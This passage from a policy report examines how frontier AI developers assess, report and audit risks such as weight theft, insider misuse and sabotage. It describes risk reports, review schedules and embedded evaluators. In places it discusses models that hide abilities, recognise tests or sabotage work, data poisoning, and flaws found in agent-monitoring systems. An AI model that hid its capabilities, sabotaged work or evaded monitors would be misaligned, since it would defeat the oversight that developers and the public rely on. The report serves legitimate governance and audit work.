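The rows on stolen weights are the most surprising. Theft of weights may be the worst thing that can happen to a developer, yet neither state requires a report until somebody has died or been injured, or the theft has contributed to a catastrophe. By then the thief could have been running the model for months. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require a report within 72 hours of any unauthorised access to weights. According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would also override the two state laws on incident reporting, but would give the government no power to demand documents or testimony about an incident.

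The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Suppose investigators find strong evidence on 1 March that stolen weights contributed to an injury, and confirm it on 20 March. The New York report is due on 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March and has until 4 April. New York's rule is better for this purpose because a company can't gain time by investigating slowly.

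Most near misses fall outside these deadlines. When contractors used a stray key to reach Mythos Preview, nobody stole weights and there is no sign that anyone got hurt, so the incident wouldn't meet either state's definition of a critical safety incident. Under the EU Code, it could count as a near miss and require the developer to review its Model Report, but again with no fixed number of days. A developer therefore needs its own deadline for cases like this. Delaney and colleagues propose 14 days for updating the safety argument after a change undermines it.

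### Why programmes combine dates and triggers

With a fixed date, it is easy to check whether a report arrived on time, and nobody has to admit that anything is wrong before the work begins. But a team can meet the date by resubmitting the old report with a new cover page. Requiring up-to-date figures in every report, such as the number of people with helpful-only access and the share of traffic that was logged, helps prevent this. The Code also requires a changelog explaining what changed in each update and why, which makes an empty update easier to spot.

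Triggering events direct reassessment to where the risk has changed, but someone has to declare that one has occurred. Under the Code, the developer decides whether it has reasonable grounds for an update. The manager who first hears about a problem may be the one whose launch a reassessment would delay. Measure 7.2 partly addresses this by having the developer state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail. It is easier to write "any contractor gets access to an unreleased model" in January than to argue for a reassessment in April, when the contractors are already at work.

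Triggers can also miss small changes that add up. Suppose a developer reassesses whenever a single change raises a risk by 10% or more, and over a quarter its engineers make ten changes that each raise it by 5%. None of them triggers a reassessment, but together they raise the risk by 63% (1.05^10 = 1.63). Delaney and colleagues recommend quarterly reports partly as a backstop for such cases.

The formula from the start of this section gives a rough estimate of the effect of combining triggers with scheduled reviews. Suppose triggers catch 70% of new weaknesses, which the developer fixes within half a month on average, and scheduled reviews have to find the other 30%.

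| Programme | Average time a weakness stays open |
|---|---|
| Quarterly reviews with a 50% chance of detection, no triggers | 4.5 months |
| Triggers and yearly reviews with a 90% chance of detection | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 7.3 = 2.5 months |
| Triggers and quarterly reviews with a 50% chance of detection | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.7 months |
| Triggers alone | No limit, because nobody looks for the other 30% |

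The combined figures are probably too optimistic, since a weakness that nobody noticed when it appeared may also be harder to find in a review. But the table shows that good triggers make the choice between yearly and quarterly reviews less important. Scheduled reviews can also test the triggers. If staff record every event they considered but decided not to declare, the next reviewers can check whether those decisions were right.

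### The objection that fixed dates are not risk-based

Companies have objected to fixed dates since the EU Code was in draft. The second draft would have required developers to report every six months on whether their Framework was adequate and whether they were following it. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft argued that these reports "are not risk-based" and would divert safety engineers and researchers to redundant paperwork. It wanted updates only when the developer judged that a major shift in a model's risk made them necessary. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent its comments to the economics ministry in February 2025.

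Others complained about the amount of reporting in general. Twelve digital industry associations called the third draft's reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final version's simplifications but still wanted much less bureaucracy.

The final Code partly addressed Microsoft's objection. Framework assessments are now due every 12 months unless an event triggers one sooner. The six-month interval still applies to Model Reports, but a developer doesn't need to send one if its model hasn't changed, and it can reuse earlier assessments that are still valid.

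Microsoft was right that time alone is a poor measure of risk. Its alternative would work well for changes that a company recognises as important, but not for problems it doesn't know about. Anthropic didn't know that its classifiers weren't running on the feedback platforms, so it had no reason to declare a major shift in risk. A company also has an interest in deciding that no update is necessary.

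A better response to the objection is to set a different interval for each entry in the register, much as nuclear inspectors check separated plutonium more often than low-enriched uranium. The developer can choose the longest average duration of misuse it would accept and solve the formula for T. If it wants misuse of a helpful-only model to last no more than a month on average, and each review has a 50% chance of detecting it, it needs a review every 1/(2 − 0.5) = 0.67 months, or about 20 days. If better logs raise the chance of detection to 90%, a review every seven weeks is enough. For small frauds through stolen keys, the developer might accept an average of six months, which at a 50% chance of detection means a review every four months.

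## What frontier developers assess and publish

Developers are largely free to choose which risks they assess and how much of the results they publish, so even frequent reviews can leave a risk uncovered. Anthropic publishes a long report on all its public models every few months, while OpenAI spreads similar material over several documents. The policies of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are mostly about what a single model can do.

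### What Anthropic has promised to report

Anthropic's reports follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has had five versions since February 2026. The original policy set safeguards for each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new design is so flexible that readers mostly have to trust the company. This matters for misuse by insiders because the strictest controls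 on staff and leaders are among the industry-wide recommendations.

Each Risk Report has to analyse at least four threats:

- People with basic technical training use a model to make a chemical or biological weapon.
- A well-funded team uses a model to develop a new weapon of this kind, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.
- Misaligned models, whose behaviour departs from what their developer intended, sabotage important work.
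- Models automate so much research that AI progress speeds up dramatically.

The report covers every public model in use on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic has to include an unreleased model only if it significantly raises the risk of sabotage or of automated research. Anthropic could therefore leave out an internal model whose main new danger was helping an employee make a weapon, although it may include such a model voluntarily.

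Anthropic's experts draft the report, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, normally receive it afterwards. They must approve it only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on other developers' models being risky too. So the chief executive, who could abuse more access than almost anyone, has the final say on whether the assessment is adequate. Two rules partly make up for this. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

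Anthropic also publishes safety goals and assesses itself on them. One goal was to develop an internal method that finds ways round its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. A goal with a deadline and a stated test is easier to check than a general promise, even when the company assesses itself.

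### The August 2026 Risk Report

The latest report appeared on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July. It runs to 186 pages. More than 60 of them are about sabotage by models, according to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), and this part has the most explicit argument. Anthropic breaks the risk down roughly as follows:

risk = probability that a form of misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards miss

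It then adds up the results for known problems, unknown problems that affect most of a model's behaviour, and unknown problems that appear only in particular situations. Anthropic argues that the known problems do little catastrophic harm, and that it would probably have noticed a widespread problem because its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi accepts the equation but doubts that it is useful, because nobody can measure its terms. According to thezvi, the argument points to a "very low" risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain.

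One step in this argument covers deliberate interference, such as someone poisoning a model's training data, and Anthropic rates that risk "low". As thezvi points out, the total risk then can't be lower than "low", however well the rest of the argument holds up. For an assessor of insider misuse, this step is the best place to start in the sabotage section, which is mostly about models acting on their own.

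Anthropic lists four limitations. Models may hide their abilities better, and recognise tests more often, than it believes. Abilities could jump suddenly as models grow, and some misalignment may appear only in situations that testers haven't tried. thezvi mainly objects to Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. The company names eight ways in which sabotage could happen and explains why each is unlikely. But if it prepared for those eight, its success with them is weak evidence that it would handle a ninth. The same objection applies to any register of human misuse scenarios.

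Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before. Its threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation. In its example, if a year of progress is normally equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in July but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold.

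On 10 November, five days after that review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. Anthropic recommends its controls on insiders, including the chief executive, at this threshold, so by its own reasoning the industry now needs them.

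For weapons that people already know how to make, Anthropic's case depends heavily on safeguards: classifiers, checks on customers exempt from them, bug bounties and investigations of suspicious accounts. This dependence is why the gap on its feedback platforms led Anthropic to raise its February rating. For new weapons, the August rating is "low" with substantial uncertainty, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

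Anthropic's policy treats theft of weights as another route to the harms in the four threats, not as a separate threat. A developer should therefore be able to argue that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights makes a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic's February report had an appendix of about two pages on weight security. For new weapons, the policy recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4. But in its own plan, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 standard, which in February did not cover sophisticated insiders. With one rating for theft and ordinary use together, a reader can't tell whether "low" means that both routes are well defended or that good classifiers make up for weaker security.

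Hacking by customers has no chapter or rating either. ai.rud.is notes that hacking was still the biggest reason for changes across the report, including those to monitoring, data retention and weight security. thezvi also finds the omission odd, but accepts that hacking may not be catastrophic enough on its own to qualify. The ratings therefore leave out most of the misuse Anthropic has documented. Of the seven kinds of harm in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), only biological misuse falls under one of the four threats.

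Anthropic's sabotage rating rose from "very low" in the first edition, in February, to "very low, but higher than for previous models" for Mythos Preview in April, and to "low" by August. The ratings for new weapons and automated research are harder to compare because Anthropic rewrote both thresholds between editions. The new weapons threshold now covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts, which thezvi considers too narrow. In these two categories, "low" in August therefore means something slightly different from "low" in February. Anthropic could make the ratings comparable with little extra work by rating its models against both the old and new definitions for one edition.

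### OpenAI's frameworks and safety cases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. As at Anthropic, outsiders mostly can't see how often management rejects such recommendations.

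In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in the EU and California. It overlaps with the older framework but may define catastrophic risk differently. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. This follows the EU schedule and does not commit OpenAI to publishing a new report each time.

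OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers models from research through internal use to release. It discusses misuse under release, while the part on internal use is about testing whether models are aligned and monitoring their behavior. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This monitoring could also catch an employee who uses an agent to copy files, but it might miss one who only asks a helpful-only model questions about a virus, because that doesn't require tools.

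OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Developers of aircraft and nuclear plants already write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than an aircraft's. According to IT之家, OpenAI accepts that this process will slow its releases.

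Safety cases for each training run would be more frequent than Risk Reports and easier to tie to decisions, but narrower in subject. OpenAI's guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. A safety case could also argue, with access records as evidence, that nobody can copy a half-trained model or start an unapproved run from it. That would add human misuse to a process OpenAI is already building.

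### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

METR's comparison shows how the other four developers approached the problem in December 2025. Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. One of them covers models that give attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind also tracks harmful manipulation, which the other three don't list.

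Meta's framework comes closest to a misuse register because its thresholds start from written threat scenarios. In one, small groups with low or moderate skill learn to carry out complex biological work, and in another, a well-resourced group of skilled people scales up production of a dangerous agent. Each scenario specifies the actor's skill, which makes it easier to test than a broad description such as "the model assists with weapons". If a model reaches the critical level and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta stops development.

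Microsoft grades models as low, medium, high or critical. A model that gives an existing expert some help with a known weapon is "medium", and one that gives such an expert meaningful help with a new weapon is "high". Microsoft's framework also requires a screening test at least every six months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. xAI divides its risks into malicious use and loss of control, and relies more on numerical benchmarks than the other developers do.

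None of the threats that METR lists for these four companies concerns an employee who diverts compute or a leader who exempts himself from the rules. The companies' policies focus on what a model could help somebody do and contain much less about who inside the company can use it.

### The developers compared

The table covers the documents and passages described above. "Not stated" means these sources don't address the point. A company may cover it in another document, or do the work without writing it down.

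| Developer | Schedule | Insiders | Compute | Access counts | Outside review | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Recommends controls up to the chief executive; sophisticated insiders outside its security standard in February | Plans to log critical development work; chip use not stated | For the feedback platforms only | METR reviewed two sections of the August report | Legal, commercial, dangerous and private details |
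| OpenAI | Considers updates to model reports at least every 6 months | Monitors models in internal use; human insiders not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Four outside assessors since November | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Covers when to evaluate; interval not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Oversight intended; details not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Covers when to evaluate; interval not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Oversight intended; details not stated | Not stated |
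| Microsoft | Screening test at least every 6 months | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Oversight intended; details not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Oversight intended; details not stated | Not stated |

The column on insiders probably makes some companies look worse than they are. Five of the six signed at least the safety chapter of the EU Code in 2025, and that chapter's security commitment covers insiders. The sixth, Meta, refused to sign. The column on compute is less likely to have this problem, because nothing in that commitment specifically requires a developer to account for its chip-hours.

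### How independent reviewers scored the policies

In its comparison, METR checks each policy for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and security for model weights. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have all nine. xAI has six and lacks conditions for halting development, a commitment to test a model's full capabilities, and rules on when to evaluate. METR doesn't grade the quality of each element, so a vague sentence counts the same as a detailed procedure.

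The French non-profit SaferAI used a much stricter method. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Nearly all the companies did not say in numbers how much risk they would accept or search systematically for risks they hadn't thought of.

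A policy can have all nine of METR's elements and still score no more than 35% with SaferAI. Part of the gap comes from SaferAI's preference for numerical risk estimates, a method it also develops and promotes. Someone who thinks such estimates are guesswork would mark the companies less harshly. The lack of a systematic search for unknown risks is a more serious finding, because such a search might have identified Anthropic's feedback platforms.

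The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, grades companies more broadly. For its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, outside experts reviewed evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The index didn't include Microsoft. These expert judgements are useful for a rough ranking, but the index is so broad that a C+ is weak evidence of how well a company guards against misuse by insiders or misuse of compute.

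All three comparisons predate Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. METR, for instance, credited Anthropic for halting conditions in a version of its policy that Anthropic has since replaced.

### The dispute over publication

Developers give two main reasons for withholding details. Anthropic's *Pilot Risk Report* (2025) left out text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text that offered too little public benefit to justify its release. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gave another reason in November after the company redacted much of a METR study of its research. He said that explaining exactly what had sped up the work would show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work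 harder to check.

Critics reply that outsiders can't test a conclusion without the evidence behind it. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains that the redactions removed the analysis of what might slow AI research, which is central to any forecast. METR acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

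Risk ratings expressed only in words are harder to check against outcomes than numerical ones. Suppose a developer publishes 20 independent scenarios and gives each a 5% chance of producing a near miss within a year. It should expect one scenario to produce a near miss. If the estimates were right, the chance of five or more doing so would be about 0.3%, so if five did, the estimates were very probably too low. A developer that had rated all 20 scenarios "low" could still claim to have been right. This test would work for near misses and the smaller failures that come before catastrophes, but not for catastrophes themselves, which are too rare.

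The two sides are often talking about different information.

| Information | Case for withholding it | What outsiders lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert levels and weaknesses still open | Strong, because attackers could use them | Little, if a reviewer with access confirms that the alerts work |
| Causes of faster research | Commercial, plus the risk of speeding up competitors | The means to check forecasts |
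| Number of people with helpful-only access; share of traffic in the logs | Weak, if the figures are rounded | A way to see whether exposure has grown |
| Weaknesses already fixed | Weak | Evidence of how well earlier assessments worked |
| What "low" and "very low" mean | None that the developers have given | Any way to show that a rating was wrong |

Developers can also argue that regulators see the sensitive parts in confidence. This is true of the Model Reports sent to the EU's AI Office and the summaries of internal risk sent to California, but not of risks those documents leave out. For example, California's definition seems to exclude cyberattacks that an employee personally directs, so they could be missing from both a developer's public report and its confidential summary. Confidential access is a good reason to withhold a description of the monitoring system from the public only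 if a regulator receives that description.

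## Who checks the assessments

When a developer publishes a risk rating but withholds the evidence, readers have to rely on someone who has seen that evidence. This could be an internal or external auditor, or an embedded assessor, who works inside the company with almost as much access as an employee.

| | Internal audit | External audit | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do safeguards work as the policy says? | Does the company meet stated criteria? | What has the company missed? |
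| Strength | Can look at nearly everything, all year | Gives outsiders a conclusion they can use | Can follow unexpected leads through live systems and staff |
| Weakness | Leaders may control its budget and careers | Often relies on records that the company supplies | Access depends on what the company agrees to |

### Internal audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices a developer must make about scope, staffing, timing and access to information.

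They divide audits into three levels. Model-level audits check, for example, whether classifiers reliably block harmful answers. System-level audits cover access controls, logging, incident response and the protection of model weights. Governance-level audits cover board oversight, release decisions and the power to override safeguards.

| Level | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
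|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Less quickly | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Slowly | Low | Low |

Most misuse by insiders falls under the system and governance levels. A system-level audit could have found that logging was off on Anthropic's feedback platforms, and a governance-level audit could examine a chief executive's exemptions from the rules. These levels are also cheaper to audit because ordinary IT and governance auditors already have many of the skills needed, so a shortage of AI safety specialists is a poor reason to delay these audits.

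The audit team can be in-house, outsourced or mixed. In a mixed team, a chief audit executive employed by the company brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team because the company can give its own staff and the specialists different levels of access without losing outside credibility. They also recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies. Major models come out about every 110 days, so auditing one model a year would miss about two in three releases. A yearly audit of the board's oversight, however, may be enough.

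Internal auditors report to the board. If the chief executive controls the board, a useful precaution would be to have outside directors set the chief audit executive's pay and approve that person's dismissal.

Measure 8.1 of the EU Code requires developers to say who oversees serious risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who assures the board or another suitable independent body that the process is adequate. The Code presumes that a developer complies if, among other things, it gives the assurance role to someone such as a chief audit executive, backed by an internal audit function or an equivalent. The executive who monitors the risks can't also run research or product development. Developers need external assurance only "as appropriate", so a company could satisfy this measure without hiring an outside auditor.

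### External audit and its four levels

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes outsiders who review how a developer did its own assessment from those who test the result with independent methods. For the sample entry about a helpful-only model, a reviewer might ask where the 2% estimate came from, while a tester would open a contractor's account and try to get dangerous help.

Brundage and colleagues want external auditors to do both, with deep access to confidential information. Their proposed audit covers intentional misuse and model theft, and extends to the whole company, including internal use and compute allocation, so it is closer than any other published proposal to an audit of the programme this report describes. Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

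| Level | What the auditors do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess one system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted about the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
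| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Only AAL-4 would fully address the worry about leaders. If a chief executive hid a training run and had the records changed, an honest auditor at AAL-2 might still report that every job had approval. A clean audit in 2026 is therefore reliable evidence only if the company is broadly honest with its auditors.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body, modelled on the one that inspects US accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

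How much access auditors need depends on what they are looking for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying their size, the number of queries they could make and their access to the audited model's internals. More queries and a larger network helped more than extra access when the task was to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to another question.

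That result came from 1,500 small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, so it may not carry over to frontier models. Still, it makes sense that an auditor can find many honest mistakes from outside but needs more access to detect deception. An audit of human misuse also needs evidence that the experiment didn't cover, such as approval records and access logs.

### Embedded assessment

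Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, identify seven questions that a developer and its embedded assessors have to settle.

| Question | Options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring of AI agents, agents' permissions, alignment | At least these three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work |
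| How long do they stay? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When do they investigate? | At the developer's choice, periodically, after an event, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least quarterly |
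| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually government if they fail to act |

The main advantage is that assessors can follow leads. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several flaws that the company didn't know about. Developers worry that assessors will see trade secrets or embarrassing facts, and helping the assessors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised visits, limits on what assessors take away, and a narrow right for developers to redact. Assessors would say whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

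The three minimum subjects all concern AI models acting on their own. Some of this work would also reveal human misuse, since employees and agents often use the same permissions, but nobody would be looking for a manager who diverts chips to a private project. Charnock and colleagues mention protection of weights as a later extension, but a developer should include it from the start. The developer should also list the assessors as insiders in its risk register.

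### An audit of access to weights

In a fictional audit, a developer's policy lets 50 named people read the weights of its best model, and an internal auditor wants to know whether actual access matches the policy.

The auditor starts with a criterion specific enough that the company could fail it: nobody can read the weights without a current need that two people have approved in advance. The security team then supplies the approval records, but the auditor gets the list of accounts with access directly from the storage system and the list of current staff from the personnel department, so that the team being examined doesn't control all the evidence.

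In six months the company granted access 240 times, often to the same people for short periods. The auditor draws a random sample of 60 grants and reads each request to judge whether the need was real. If 12 of the 240 grants broke the rule, the sample would have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If only one did, the chance would be 25%. A thief may need only one bad grant, so the auditor also uses a computer to check that every account on the storage system matches an approval.

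The auditor also tests the safeguard, because it can be broken even when the records are accurate. An engineer without approval tries to open a dummy file stored under the same protection as the weights, and someone with approval tries to copy that file to a personal drive. Both attempts should fail and set off an alert.

Suppose both attempts fail and the alerts arrive, but three of the 60 requests were for projects that had already ended. The computer match also turns up a backup account with no approval. Another 14 engineers know its password, so 64 people can actually read the weights. The sample suggests about 12 of the 240 grants are outdated, although it could easily be half or twice that. The backup account is the more serious finding, because the log can't show which of the 14 used it.

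A remedy needs an owner and a deadline. The head of infrastructure has a week to replace the shared password with individual logins for those who need them, and a month to make access expire when a project ends. In the meantime, the manager of the register entry raises the access count to 64 and relies less on the log.

Three months later, the auditor repeats the computer match and both copying tests, and draws a sample of 60 from the 120 grants made since the fix. A clean sample wouldn't prove that all 120 followed the rule, because if four had broken it, there would still be a 6% chance of drawing none of them.

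Outside assessors don't always get to confirm that flaws have been fixed. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 and found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

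### What happens when companies pay their own auditors

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half, chosen at random, were each assigned a random auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams remeasured some of these auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories still chose and paid their auditors.

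Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so incompetence can't explain the false reports.

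The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or remeasurement mattered most. A second team can also check a pollution reading by measuring again, but it can't check a "low" risk of catastrophe that way. The lesson therefore applies most directly to things an AI auditor can count, such as accounts that can read the weights, exchanges recorded in the log, and unexplained chip-hours. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a central body could afford to remeasure these at every company.

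Random assignment would be harder because the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and not all of them can do every kind of test. Many are non-profits with a strong interest in their reputation for honesty, unlike a small firm that depends on audit fees.

But an auditor can depend on a company without taking its money. An organisation that studies unreleased models can't do its job if developers stop giving it access. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and free use of products it would otherwise pay for, "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies.

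The terms of some recent tests show this imbalance. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days to examine Astra before its release, but SecureBio got only four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment because it had so little time. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of another OpenAI model under a confidentiality agreement that gave the company's communications and legal team the right to approve the post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers can allow for it, but they can't tell from the disclosure whether OpenAI changed anything.

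### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first agreement for continuing embedded evaluation, with the consulting company Accenture. Evaluators will test models and safeguards, speak directly to staff and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. That check could cover internal access controls. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises them access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

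Anthropic pays Accenture directly, the arrangement that did so badly in Gujarat. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the company says the work is too urgent to wait for a better arrangement and that long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources". In a letter published the same day, more than 100 AI researchers called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers and no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture also works with Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's tools, so it seems not to meet the first condition. NPR notes that neither company's press release addressed this conflict.

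Anthropic plans to add evaluators besides Accenture, which will also work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as the former White House adviser David Sacks question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Several evaluators with different conflicts of interest would be better than one, as long as each can publish its own conclusions.

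### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi describes the agreements in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Length and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
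| METR | Bad behaviour by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

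None of these assessments examines employees who steal weights or leaders who waive rules. thezvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which many people expect an embedded evaluator to do. thezvi also does not see Goodfire's assignment as much of an outside check, since it resembles contract work for OpenAI.

OpenAI also has considerable control over what the assessors learn. It often approves each team member and chooses which employees they can speak to, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. If an employee outside the approved group contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that assessors need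 such conversations to find their blind spots. She adds that no assessor can read Slack, the messaging service employees use.

The rules on publication are somewhat better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. By contrast, in the summer pilot METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose redactions.

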